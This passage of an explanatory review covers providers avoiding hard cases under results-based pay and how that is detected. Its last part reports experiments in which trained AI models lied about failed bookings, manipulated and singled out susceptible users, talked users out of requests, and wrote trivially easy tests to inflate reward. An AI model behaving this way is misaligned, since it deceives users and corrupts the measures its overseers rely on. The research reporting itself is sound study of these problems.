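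The contrast between disabled and unemployed clients is clearer. Full payment raised both kinds of loss among disabled clients, who cost more to serve, but raised neither among unemployed clients. Most disabled clients under full payment belonged to a type that officials had rated as having good job prospects. The administration never used these contracts for several harder types, such as people with mental impairments, so the study can't show how firms would have treated them.

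Parking is harder to observe, because the records don't show how much effort a firm put into each client. Koning and Heinrich looked for indirect evidence in how long people who found jobs had searched. A firm that concentrates on its easiest clients should place them sooner while the others wait, so if full payment by results encourages parking, these searches should be shorter. A higher placement rate can also shorten the average search, so they estimated that effect separately.

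Koning and Heinrich found no sign of parking, which means giving little help to clients who are hard to place, among clients as a whole or among the unemployed. But disabled clients who found jobs did so in about 17% less time when providers were paid entirely by results, and the difference in placement rates explained only about 3 of those 17 percentage points. They think parking is a plausible reason for the rest.

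Firms may instead have pushed everyone towards quick temporary work, which would produce the same shorter searches without neglecting anyone. The table fits this explanation too, since disabled clients got more jobs of 6 to 12 months under full payment and, less certainly, fewer longer ones. Pushing clients into such work would be closer to substitution than to parking, because the firm would be replacing a lasting job with one that was easier to find.

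The whole increase in job placements came from jobs lasting 6 to 12 months. The study also measured placement only among clients who started, so its placement rate is a form of reported success. Before any effect of full payment, about 84% of assigned clients started and 34% of those found jobs, or 28.5% of everyone assigned. Adding the estimated effects gives 81% starting and 36% of those finding jobs, or 29.3% of everyone assigned. If nobody who failed to start found work, assigned success rises by about 0.7 points, compared with 2.1 points among clients who started. Some of them did find work, so the true rise may be higher.

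Selection doesn't seem to have raised the firms' placement rates much. Groups from which firms returned more clients had lower placement rates. This relationship disappeared once Koning and Heinrich allowed for differences between firms, which suggests that badly run firms both returned more clients and placed fewer of those they kept.

### Addiction treatment

A state agency in Maine began to tie its funding of addiction treatment programmes to their performance. Shen (2003) used admission and discharge records from 1991 to 1995 to test whether outpatient programmes then admitted fewer of the most severe cases. Clients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, were the comparison group because the new contracts did not apply to the funding of their treatment.

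The share of agency-funded clients in the most severe category fell by 7% after the change, while the share among Medicaid clients rose by 2%. The rise among Medicaid clients makes it unlikely that a general fall in severity explains the result. Shen found that the contracts still clearly reduced the share of severe clients after allowing for other differences between clients, and concludes that they gave programmes a financial reason to treat easier cases.

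A severely ill patient who leaves an outpatient programme may have moved to more suitable treatment. Lu, Ma and Yuan (2003), in *Risk selection and matching in performance‐based contracting*, set out a model in which treatment works best when its intensity suits the severity of the illness. Paying a clinic by results gives it a financial reason, which it would otherwise lack, to refer patients it can't treat well to a more suitable clinic.

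This model also predicts fewer severe cases in outpatient programmes, so Shen's result doesn't show which explanation is right. Lu and colleagues tested their model, also using data from Maine, and found that performance contracts led to more referrals and a better match between severity and treatment. Their estimate for "dumping", meaning turning patients away, was positive but not statistically significant, so some dumping may have occurred alongside the better matching.

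The number of patients who left matters less than what happened to them afterwards. A clinic's choice may have helped a severely ill patient who moved from outpatient care to an intensive programme, but it harmed one who then got no treatment. Likewise, any agent may do good by handing a hard task to someone better placed to do it.

Selection did not appear in every treatment contract. In 2002, Delaware began paying outpatient programmes partly for the share of their capacity they used and partly for patients' participation and completion. The systematic review *Association of Alternative Payment and Delivery Models With Outcomes for Mental Health* reports that more patients met the participation requirements under these contracts, while programmes seemed to be treating more severely ill patients. The review also reports no evidence of adverse selection under a 2008 contract that rewarded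 the state's only detoxification provider for keeping its unit at least 90% full and for moving frequent patients into further care. Paying for full capacity may have discouraged selection, because a provider loses money on a place it leaves empty.

### Surgeons with published death rates

Publishing results can create the same kind of incentive as paying for them. From December 1990, New York published death rates for each hospital that performed coronary bypass surgery, and from 1992 for each surgeon. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but a surgeon often knows more about a patient than the records contain.

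Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) studied these "report cards" in *Is More Information Better?*, using insurance claims for elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They measured how ill each patient was by their hospital costs and days in hospital during the previous year, and compared trends in the two states with trends elsewhere.

People admitted with heart attacks served as a check on this comparison. A heart attack is an emergency, and patients usually stay at the hospital where they arrive, so surgeons have little say over which of these patients they get. Bypass surgery is usually elective, which gives surgeons more room to choose. If patients in New York and Pennsylvania had simply become healthier, the change should have appeared in both groups.

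In the two states with report cards, bypass patients' average hospital costs for the previous year, a measure of how ill they were, fell by 7% between 1990 and 1994. They hardly changed in the rest of the country. Among heart attack patients, the same measure rose by 8.5% in the two states and 9.4% elsewhere. With other differences taken into account, the report cards reduced the measured illness of bypass patients by between 3.7% and 5.3%.

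In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Among referring cardiologists, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for severely ill patients.

The report cards also led to better matching of patients to hospitals. Bypass patients at teaching hospitals were about as ill as before, so the fall in severity came from other hospitals. Heart attack patients at teaching hospitals were more severely ill than before on at least one measure, and patients within each hospital became more alike. If teaching hospitals were better at hard cases, some very ill patients benefited.

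The chance that a heart attack patient would have bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of about 13%, and healthier patients accounted for all of the rise. Angioplasty, another treatment for blocked arteries, became less common. Dranove and colleagues found that costs rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest, and concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

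Earlier researchers had judged New York's report cards much more favourably because deaths after bypass surgery had fallen sharply. Dranove and colleagues object that they studied only patients who had the operation. If surgeons turn away very ill people who would have benefited, deaths among surgical patients can fall while deaths among everyone who needed surgery rise. Counting all heart attack patients keeps the people who were turned away in the figures, much as assigned success does.

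The study's conclusion depends on a few years of data from two states, and on the assumption that nothing else changed heart care there at the same time. Its measure of illness, hospital costs in the previous year, is also rough. Most heart attack patients had no such costs, so the measure can't distinguish between them.

### Schools and the pass mark

Schools that can't select their pupils can still decide which ones to teach most intensively. Many American schools have been judged by the share of pupils who reach a set standard. Koning and Heinrich describe research showing that teachers in such systems gave more attention to "bubble kids", the pupils close to the pass mark. Koning and Heinrich regard this as a form of parking.

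Figlio and Rouse found that Florida schools under pressure to get more pupils over a minimum score concentrated on lower-achieving pupils and on the tested subjects and year groups, to the detriment of higher-achieving pupils and untested subjects. Neal and Schanzenbach found that a similar system in Chicago left out pupils far below the standard as well as those far above it.

These schools did not simply favour their easiest cases. A school gains nothing in its success rate from extra teaching for pupils who will pass anyway or who will fail whatever it does. When agents can't change their cases, rewarding them for their success rate encourages effort where it is most likely to change the result. This incentive was bad for the weakest pupils in Chicago, but in Florida it directed help towards pupils in the lower part of the range.

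### Room to choose and reason to choose

To select cases, people and firms need both the ability to choose and a reason to. *Scope and Incentives for Risk Selection in Health Insurance Markets* compares nine national insurance systems on these two conditions. The studies of training and treatment differ on both.

| Setting | Room to choose | What depended on results | Change in cases |
|---|---|---|---|
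| US job training (Cragg) | Considerable, where applicants outnumbered places | Part of an agency's budget | Inexperienced men's lead in enrolment fell from 2.8 to 2.3 times in some states |
| Dutch job placement (Koning and Heinrich) | Little, since officials assigned clients | The whole fee, instead of about half | 0.6 points more returned; 2.3 points more never started |
| Maine addiction treatment (Shen) | Some, through admission and referral | State funding | Most severe cases down 7%, against a 2% rise in the comparison group |
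| Heart surgery (Dranove and colleagues) | Considerable, since most operations were elective | Reputation | Measured illness down by 3.7% to 5.3% |

The effects can't be ranked because each study measured difficulty differently. A strong financial incentive was neither necessary nor sufficient for a clear response. Dutch firms risked losing their whole fee but returned very few clients. Surgeons earned nothing directly from good report cards, but most of those surveyed said they had become more selective.

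An agent's freedom to choose easier cases also depends on what the principal can see. The Dutch administration monitored how many clients each firm sent back, and the share sent back fell from 2.8% in 2002 to 1.3% in 2005. Over the same years, the share who never started rose from 11.8% to 15.6%. Changes in the mix of clients may account for much of that rise, but a firm that wanted to avoid hard cases had more to gain if those clients never started, which the administration did not monitor, than if it sent them back. Similarly, an AI assistant penalised only for open refusals could still avoid hard tasks by talking users out of their requests.

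## How is case selection detected in contracts?

A provider may have unusually easy cases because it chose them, because the principal sent them, or because people with hard cases withdrew on their own. The caseload looks the same in all three situations, so investigators have to examine the people who never reached the provider, what happened when the payment rules changed, or how the provider treats two people whose cases differ only in difficulty.

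### Following applicants through every stage

The simplest test for cream skimming compares the people in a programme with everyone who was eligible for it. Heckman and Smith (2011), in *Do the Determinants of Program Participation Data Provide Evidence of Cream Skimming?*, show how this can mislead. They studied federal job training under the Job Training Partnership Act, using a national household survey and data from four centres in the National JTPA Study, the experiment described earlier. They divided the route into the programme into four stages, so that a person's chance of taking part is

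P(eligible) × P(aware, if eligible) × P(accepted, if aware) × P(enrolled, if accepted).

The law decided who was eligible, and local staff had little influence over who had heard of the programme. Cream skimming can therefore explain little, if any, of the difference between groups that arises at those two stages.

Other things being equal, women who had not completed tenth grade were about as likely to take part as women who had finished high school. They were eligible more often, which raised their chance of taking part by 0.125 percentage points, but fewer of them knew about the programme, which lowered it by 0.096 points. They lost another 0.012 points at acceptance and 0.018 at enrolment. The overall chance of taking part was about 3%. Someone who compared participants only with eligible women would have found the least educated underrepresented and might have blamed the agencies, although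 about three quarters of the shortfall came from lower awareness. Among eligible people who had not taken part, only 35% of men and 42% of women recognised the programme by its local name, and fewer than half of those knew that they qualified.

Looking at each stage can also reveal a disadvantage that the totals hide. Black men were more likely than similar white men to take part, because more of them were eligible and aware of the programme. But those who knew about it were less likely to be accepted, and those accepted were less likely to enrol. Heckman and Smith think staff discretion may have played a part.

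Staff had the most control over enrolment and the most reason to use it, since only enrolled people counted towards an agency's results. Some enrolment patterns fit cream skimming. Among accepted applicants, young men who had never worked were 13 percentage points less likely to enrol than young men with jobs, and women receiving Food Stamps were 5 percentage points less likely to enrol than other women.

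Heckman and Smith put most weight on differences between centres. Staff who arranged on-the-job training could delay enrolling someone until an employer had agreed to take them. Fort Wayne relied most on this kind of training. After adjustment for the characteristics of those accepted, its enrolment rate was 16 percentage points lower than Corpus Christi's for men and 23 points lower for women. They explain the gap partly by saying that Corpus Christi offered mainly classroom training, but this fits poorly with their own figures, because Jersey City recommended classroom training more often than Corpus Christi (46% of participants against 34%) and its enrolment rates were lower still.

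Heckman and Smith found only modest evidence of cream skimming. The introduction to the book by Heckman and colleagues that contains their chapter calls cream skimming an important feature of the programme, but the chapter's results support the weaker wording. The evidence is likely weak partly because the federal formula for adjusting agencies' targets covered many of the characteristics in the analysis, which reduced the reward for selecting on them. The formula did not reduce the reward for selecting on work experience, which Cragg studied. Agencies also answered to local politicians, employers and community groups, who had their own views about whom to serve.

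The method is weakest at the stages that matter most, because applicants make choices there too. People with good job prospects may also be more determined to finish an application, so cream skimming is only one explanation if they get further. If they don't get further, staff may still have favoured them, but a stronger factor outweighed that preference. Caseworkers sometimes required extra visits to weed out people they thought weren't serious, and the data don't distinguish a person who gave up after the third visit from one who lost interest.

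### Comparing the cases assigned with the cases served

When the principal assigns the cases, it has a list it can use to check which ones the agent served. Koning and Heinrich used such a list to count the Dutch clients whom firms sent back and those who never started.

Suppose an official sends a provider 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones, and the provider ends up serving all the easy cases and 25 of the hard ones. If 25 people had dropped out at random, about half would have been easy cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison assumes that the provider had no say in the list and that someone else recorded how hard each case was. It shows that hard cases dropped out between assignment and service, but not whether the provider turned those people away, talked them out of taking part or lost track of them.

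The principal also needs its own definition of "served". American agencies enrolled some jobseekers only once they had found work, and often waited to enrol classroom trainees until they had turned up to class. The people who were accepted but not enrolled can therefore include both those who got no help and those whose help went unrecorded. Parked clients cause the opposite problem, because they are recorded as served even though the provider ignored them after enrolment.

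### Comparing behaviour before and after the payment rules change

If a provider's cases become easier just after its pay starts to depend on results, the new rules are an obvious possible cause. The Dutch study and the study of surgeons' report cards both added a comparison group that the change didn't affect. This helps rule out other causes, but it fails if something else happens to only one of the groups.

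Governments often change several rules at once. In the early 1990s the US Department of Labor began measuring trainees' employment three months after they left instead of on the day they left, and stopped judging agencies on their costs. Heckman and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Gerald Marschke that separated the effects of the two reforms. The later measurement date seems to have encouraged intensive training that raised long-term earnings. Dropping the cost measure led agencies to offer more vocational classes, which were the longest and most expensive kind of training and raised earnings least. The two effects offset each other, so comparing earnings gains before and after the reforms would have missed both.

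Marschke's study is also one of the few that can detect something like substitution, because the records show which service each person got. Its figures suggest that the cost measure mostly kept agencies away from classes that did little good, which complicates the official account that it pushed them towards "quick fix" services. The study doesn't rule out that the measure also led agencies to cut corners within each kind of training.

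The economist Brian Jacob found that maths and reading scores in Chicago rose sharply after the city began holding schools accountable for them in 1996–97. Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, held more pupils back a year and gave less attention to science and social studies. Jacob detected these other changes, which he could not have seen from the scores alone, by also looking at where pupils were placed and what they studied.

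The timing of a rule change can make its effect harder to measure. *Making Government Accountable* (Courty and Marschke, 2003) describes how the job-training measures developed by trial and error, as the government set a measure, local managers learned to game it and the government revised it. If officials change a rule when gaming is at its worst, some of the improvement that follows might have happened anyway.

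Pascal Courty and Marschke later proposed a more general test, which Heckman and colleagues also describe. It compares how closely a measure tracks the principal's real aim before and after the measure starts to count. Before agencies are rewarded for high scores, those with high scores may well be the ones whose trainees benefit most. Once the score brings money, some agencies will raise it in ways that don't help trainees, and the link should weaken. Courty and Marschke found some evidence of this when the three-month measures were introduced. The test requires a separate estimate of the real benefit, which is usually hard to get, and a weaker link shows only that agencies distorted the measure, not whether they did so by selecting cases.

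### Looking for suspicious timing

American agencies could keep a trainee's record open for up to 90 days after training, so they could choose when to report the result. An agency that wanted a high employment rate would close the records of employed trainees at once, close those of unemployed trainees on the day they found work, and leave the rest open until day 90.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, checked the dates and found this pattern. The government judged agencies by an employment rate, which the pattern raised from 47.0% to 58.3% without anyone receiving better training.

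The end of the programme year gave agencies another opportunity to choose which cases counted. Suppose an agency wins an award if at least 60% of the trainees whose records it closes that year have jobs. By the last day it has closed 200 records, 126 of them (63%) for people with jobs. It also has 30 open records for people who have finished training but are out of work. It can close up to E / S − N of these and still meet the standard, where E is the number of closed records for people with jobs, S is the standard and N is the total number of records already closed. Here that is 126 / 0.6 − 200 = 10, so the agency should close 10 and carry the other 20 into next year.

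Suppose an agency has closed the cases of 200 trainees this year and has 30 unemployed trainees whose cases it can close now or next year. If 150 of the 200 had jobs, the agency could close all 30 cases now and still meet the standard. If only 110 had jobs, it would miss the standard either way, so it should also close all 30 now to start the new year without them. Agencies far above or far below the standard should therefore close the cases of their unemployed trainees at the end of the year, while those just above it should hold some back.

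Courty and Marschke found that agencies closed the records of unemployed trainees sooner if the training ended in the last three months of the programme year, and sooner still if the agency was far above or far below its standard. The programme year ended in June, when many of the community colleges that taught trainees were also finishing their terms. The college calendar could have caused a rush of closures in June, but it wouldn't explain why the rush depended on how far an agency was from its standard. The economist Paul Oyer dealt with the same problem in a study of company sales by comparing similar firms whose financial years ended in different months. He found that sales varied more around the end of each firm's own year.

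Courty and Marschke argue that moving dates did real damage and wasn't just harmless bookkeeping that the government could allow for by raising the standard. Trainees' earnings rose less at agencies that moved dates more. Agencies were also more likely to cut training short in June, and people who were in training that month gained less. The difference between agencies could just mean that badly run ones both moved dates and trained people poorly. The evidence from June is more persuasive because it depends on when people trained as well as where.

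Timing evidence is convincing when the pattern makes sense only under the exact terms of the contract. This also limits its use, because an investigator needs to know those terms in detail. It is hard to tell from dates whom an agency turned away. Dates are more useful for finding failures that an agency keeps out of its score, including cases it leaves open until a deadline.

### Sending matched enquiries

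Someone who gives up before applying usually leaves no record. Audit studies avoid this problem because researchers send the enquiries themselves. They make the messages identical except for one randomly assigned detail, then compare the replies.

Bergman and McFarlin (2020), in *Education for All?*, did this with 6,452 American schools in 29 states and Washington, D.C. Some were charter schools, which are publicly funded but have more freedom over money, staff and teaching than other public schools. The rest were traditional public schools in areas where families can choose between schools. Charter schools that receive federal money must hold a lottery when they have too many applicants. This prevents them from openly picking the children who are easiest to teach, but they can still influence who applies.

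In the emails, fictitious parents asked whether anyone could apply to the school and how. Some gave no other information about the child. Others added a sentence signalling poor behaviour, low grades, good grades and attendance, or a serious special need. Chalkbeat's *Want a charter school application?* (2018) quotes one version of the special-needs message: "Her IEP says she has to be taught in a separate room". An IEP sets out the services a school district must legally provide to a child with a disability. Each school got two different messages a few weeks apart.

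The table shows the reply rate for the plain message, then the change in percentage points for each of the others, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Message | All schools | Traditional public schools | Charter schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message | 53.3% | 49.6% | 54.8% |
| Special need | −5.2 (1.0) | −0.2 (2.1) | −6.5 (1.1) |
| Poor behaviour | −7.0 (1.1) | −5.3 (2.1) | −7.6 (1.3) |
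| Low grades | −2.4 (1.1) | −4.4 (2.1) | −1.5 (1.3) |
| Good grades and attendance | 0.1 (1.4) | 1.3 (2.1) | −0.5 (2.0) |

Charter and traditional schools were both less likely to answer the parent of a badly behaved child, but only charter schools were less likely to answer the parent of a child with a special need. That difference also appeared in the second of the experiment's two rounds, which paired each charter school with a nearby traditional school and sent both the same messages. If charter schools ignored emails about special needs because they take longer to answer or have to go to a specialist, traditional schools should have ignored them more often too.

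A school can also discourage a parent in its reply, so trained readers judged whether each reply was encouraging. Bergman and McFarlin counted no reply as not encouraging, so the comparison includes schools that didn't answer. Traditional schools sent encouraging replies to 19.5% of plain messages. Mentioning poor behaviour lowered this rate by 8.3 percentage points, and mentioning low grades lowered it by 6.5. Charter schools encouraged parents of children with special needs 4.4 points less often than other parents, while traditional schools treated the two groups alike.

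This is the evidence on discouragement that comes closest to an outcome-based contract, but the schools may have been trying to save money rather than protect their results. On average, a child with special needs costs more than twice as much to educate as other children, and a child with severe disabilities can cost ten times as much. In states that repaid at least part of what schools actually spent on such children, charter schools answered the special-need message almost as often as the plain one. That comparison was exploratory, and those states may differ from the rest in other ways. The drop in replies for low grades and bad behaviour is harder to attribute to either motive, because such pupils may both cost more and lower a school's results.

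Nearly half of the plain messages got no answer, so the method can't show bias at a single school from one ignored email and instead relies on averages over many enquiries. Bergman and McFarlin also couldn't tell how many real families gave up because a school didn't write back. They tested only one signal of disability, which described an especially expensive need. An audit also depends on the agent believing that the enquiry is real, since an agent that can recognise a test can behave well until it ends. Some education agencies nevertheless run audits of this kind by telephone, with callers who pose as parents.

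### Assigning cases at random and counting all of them

If a principal assigns cases to providers at random, each provider gets about the same mix of difficulty. The principal can then compare providers by their assigned success, which is measured across everyone assigned to them, including people they turned away, neglected or persuaded to leave. A provider can't improve this figure by losing its hard cases.

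Random assignment alone doesn't stop parking, as the British Work Programme showed. The protection comes from counting everyone assigned, so the principal has to find out what happened to people the provider no longer sees. The principal would also have to send each provider nearly 700 people to have an 80% chance of telling one that succeeds with 60% of them from one that succeeds with 52.5%, at the 5% significance level.

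A provider may have a low figure because it dropped its hard cases, parked them, or tried its best and failed. Comparing providers separately on hard and easy cases narrows this down, because a provider that does as well as others on easy cases but much worse on hard ones is either neglecting the hard ones or bad at handling them. Records of the time and services each person received can help to tell which.

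A randomized experiment can't detect selection that happens before the random draw. In the National JTPA Study, applicants had usually taken tests and received a written plan before they entered the lottery, so the experiment couldn't show who had given up or been discouraged earlier. Bergman and McFarlin make the same point about studies that compare children who won and lost a charter school's admission lottery. The comparison is valid for the children who applied, but if a school ignores emails from the parents of hard-to-teach children, fewer of those children will enter the lottery.

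### What each method can reveal

The methods work best in combination, since each one misses some forms of steering.

| Method | Case selection | Parking | Discouragement | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow applicants through every stage | Suggestive, at stages that staff influence | No | Only as unexplained withdrawals | No |
| Compare cases assigned with cases served | Yes, if the agent had no say in the list | No, because parked cases count as served | Only as unexplained withdrawals | Only if records show both the service requested and the service given |
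| Compare behaviour before and after a rule change | Yes, with a suitable comparison group | Indirectly, through effort or waiting times | Indirectly, through a rise in withdrawals | Yes, if records show the service given |
| Look for suspicious timing | Only when agents delay enrolment until success is likely | Partly, when idle cases stay open until a deadline | No | Partly, when agents cut a service short |
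| Send matched enquiries | Yes, for refusals at first contact | No | Yes | Yes, if replies offer something easier |
| Assign at random and count every case | As a loss of success, without the cause | As a loss of success, without the cause | Only after assignment, without the cause | Only if the principal scores the original request |

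## Have trained AI systems learned to change their users to score better?

In several experiments, AI systems learned to influence their users, or the tests they had to pass, because this raised their scores. Researchers trained the same model twice and changed only the reward or the training method. None of these experiments trained an assistant to complete users' tasks and then measured whether it talked those users into easier ones. In one, an assistant learned to talk people out of bookings, but it was rewarded for their approval rather than for completing their tasks. In another, a coding agent learned to make its own task easier, but it had no user to persuade.

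### Two tests with hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues gave the first controlled demonstration, using two tests they built to be so simple that a learner should act on any incentive its training reveals. In both tests, a learner can improve its later scores by changing its own inputs, and it passes if it does not do so.

In the prediction test, the learner repeatedly guesses two random numbers, and its penalty is the squared error of each guess. Both numbers average zero, so zero is the best guess for each. But whenever the learner guesses above 0.5 for the first number, the second number is exactly zero in the next round, so the learner can predict it perfectly. Guessing just over 0.5 instead of zero adds about 0.5² = 0.25 to that round's average penalty. If the second number normally has a variance of σ², the same guess lowers the next round's average penalty by σ², so it lowers the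 total penalty over time whenever σ² is more than 0.25.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is:

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the learner up to maximise only the current round's reward, so it should defect. Cooperation counts as a failure here because the learner is giving up reward now to make its future inputs more favourable. An assistant would do something similar if it gave a discouraging reply that annoyed a user today but led to easier requests afterwards.

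Ordinary short-sighted learners passed both tests almost every time. Many failed once the researchers added population-based training, which trains a group of learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Failures were more common when the copying was frequent and when the population was large, since a large population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to cooperate. The reward was the same throughout, so the change in training method alone caused the additional failures.

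Q-learning, a method that estimates the average reward from each move, sometimes failed without any copying. If the learner's previous moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that mostly repeats itself usually gets −0.5 when it defects and 0 when it cooperates, so cooperating can look just as good. In three of the five runs that Krueger and colleagues display, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Ten of the 30 total runs failed, and only when the researchers gave the learner an invented memory of a bad result from defecting and started it as though it had just cooperated. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

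Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which moves the learners between separate copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each sacrifice. In both tests, this reduced failures to nearly the level seen with ordinary training. The main exception was a population of ten learners with copying after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

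### A simulated news service

Krueger and colleagues then simulated the article recommender described earlier, which is scored on predicting users' clicks, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who were interested in the top article became more likely to return, and seeing any type of article increased a user's interest in that type. The recommender could therefore change who used the service, which resembles case selection, and what they wanted to read, which is closer to talking users into a different request.

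With population-based training, recommenders became accurate sooner, and their users changed faster. The user base usually shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps, and users' interests moved further from where they had started. The researchers had built some change into the simulation, so the useful comparison is between recommenders of equal accuracy. Recommenders with population-based training changed their users less than ordinary ones did when accuracy was below 60%, and more only when it was above 60%. This suggests that a learner has to be fairly good at its task before it can exploit its influence.

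Context swapping did not reduce the change here. Each copy of the service soon had different users, so a recommender that moved between copies kept getting users it had not learned to predict. The overall pattern also depended on the simulation's settings, holding as long as the user types started out roughly equal in number and the user base changed faster than people's interests.

### Assistants trained on users' ratings

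Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this question in language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe, and had it talk to simulated users who rated its replies from 1 to 10. They then trained the model on the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as bad ones, and repeated the process with the new version.

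They chose four settings in which they expected trouble:

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or theft | Encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking a trip, table or event | No mention that the booking had failed | Claim success, question the plan, or carry on as if nothing had happened |
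| Advice on a risky action | The user going ahead and enjoying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree with extreme views |

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, and also in larger models with up to 27 billion parameters. One model trained only in the advice setting also lied about bookings, so a habit can spread to tasks where training never rewarded it.

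The advice setting is the closest to the news simulation, because the model's words changed what the user did, which in turn affected the user's later ratings. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic to assume harmful choices make people happy. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, which would have given influence more time to affect ratings, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not clearly increase.

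#### Singling out the users who respond

Most people would not reward a therapist for encouraging an addiction, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy setting with a mixture of users. Even when only 2% of them gave high ratings to harmful replies, the model learned to identify that group and behaved well with nearly everyone else. At first it could use notes that described those users as gullible or dependent. In a later version, the two groups were equal in size and their notes differed only in favourite colour, and the model still learned to treat people who liked red differently from people who liked blue.

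The model could also distinguish the two groups of users using only the conversation, though less accurately. When both groups opened with identical messages, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with the responsive users and 20% of those with the others. An assistant could similarly learn to discourage only the people who are likely to give up, and its average behaviour would then look normal. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely detected the changes Williams and colleagues had produced.

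#### From lying to talking users out of a booking

In the booking setting, the assistant had a tool for booking flights, hotels, restaurants and event tickets, and the user couldn't see the tool's output. The tool always returned an error, and users tended to rate the assistant poorly when it admitted this. After ordinary training, the assistant mostly lied and said the booking had gone through.

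Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by having another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant then stopped learning to lie and instead learned to cast doubt on the user's plans, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Many of these conversations got past the filter, even though it had access to the failed bookings and its instructions listed hiding an error from the user as an example of deception. This is discouragement as defined here, because the assistant leads the user to drop a request it can't fulfil and hides the real reason.

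The experiment provides only limited evidence about steering toward easier tasks. The assistant's reward was the user's rating, so it gained by avoiding a complaint and never had to complete anything. Because the tool always failed, a discouraged user missed out on an honest explanation, but the assistant couldn't have made the booking anyway. The assistant also had no reason to offer an easier task instead.

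The error message ended with an instruction not to suggest booking after an error, which may also have prompted some of the doubts. But the assistant received the same message when it learned to lie, so the message doesn't explain why the filter changed the assistant's tactic.

Their other remedy was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up 75% of the data.

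Reading a model's reasoning may not be a reliable way to catch such behaviour. When Williams and colleagues gave a trained therapy model space to think before replying, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. They used an extreme prompt to get these explanations, which may not reflect what drives a model's replies. But if a model justified discouraging users in the same way, it would be hard to distinguish this from honest advice to try something simpler.

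### Does persuasion learned in simulation work on people?

An agent must persuade users to steer them toward easier tasks, and simulated users may be easier to persuade than real ones. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different personalities chose between them. The model then trained on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, it also learned to predict the simulated people's comments.

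The trained models usually won more support than the originals, but they also produced more misleading or otherwise harmful content in 18 of 20 comparisons. With the second method, for instance, the trained Qwen model's social media posts beat the original model's 57.5% of the time, while the share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

Success and deception did not always rise together. The Llama model's social media posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of the time, but their disinformation rate fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's sales pitches became slightly more misleading but won only 50.5% of the time. Some of the dishonesty may therefore be a side effect of the extra training rather than something the audience rewarded.

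El and Zou also showed real people pairs of sales pitches, one written by the Llama model before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%, almost the same as the 55.9% among simulated customers. Misrepresentation rose only from 2.3% to 2.6% after training, so it can explain very little of that preference. Models can evidently learn from simulated people how to persuade real ones, possibly without saying anything false.

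Some learned habits work only on the simulated user. *LOGIGEN* compared an assistant trained with a predictable simulated customer to one trained with varied customers. The first assistant kept performing well as long as the same language model played the customer. When GPT-4.1 played the customer instead, that assistant's score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The assistant trained with varied customers remained stable or improved. The first assistant may have exploited its simulated customer, or it may just have adapted to one model's way of writing.

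*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a smaller effect. It compared assistants trained with language models that were only prompted to play a user against one trained with a simulator fine-tuned for the role. The first group scored at most 1.0 point lower than the other assistant when a prompted model played the user, but 2.2 points lower when the fine-tuned simulator did. Both results suggest that an assistant's success in redirecting the user it trained with would poorly predict its success with other users.

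### A coding agent that set itself easy tests

The clearest case of a model making its own work easier comes from Google DeepMind. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash short programming problems to solve in two steps. Gemini first wrote ten tests for the program, and another model rewarded it for tests that were valid and correct, but not for how much of the problem they covered. Gemini then wrote the program and was rewarded for the share of its own tests that the program passed.

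With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. In some test sets, every test had the same right answer. If the task were to identify prime numbers, for example, an agent could test only primes and then write a program that always answered "yes". The agent's measured reward rose during training, but its programs did badly on separate, thorough tests. This is substitution, as the term is used here. The agent's reported success was high because it had replaced the original problem with an easier one, but its assigned success was low.

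Farquhar and colleagues repeated the training with the same rewards, but stopped the reward for the program from reinforcing how the agent wrote its tests. The agent's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the thorough tests. Agents in both versions tried easy tests at some point, but only those in the original version, where the later reward reinforced this choice, made a habit of it. The researchers trained each version ten times, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

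The base model was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer and write an incorrect solution, to leave room for improvement during training. They believe this subtly affected what the agent explored and learned. A model trying its best might have needed easy tests less, at least on problems it could already solve.

Composer, the coding assistant that Jackson and colleagues trained on real users, put off risky work but did not change the user's request. Google's agent could rewrite the task because it had full control over the tests, but an assistant has to get the user to agree to an easier request.

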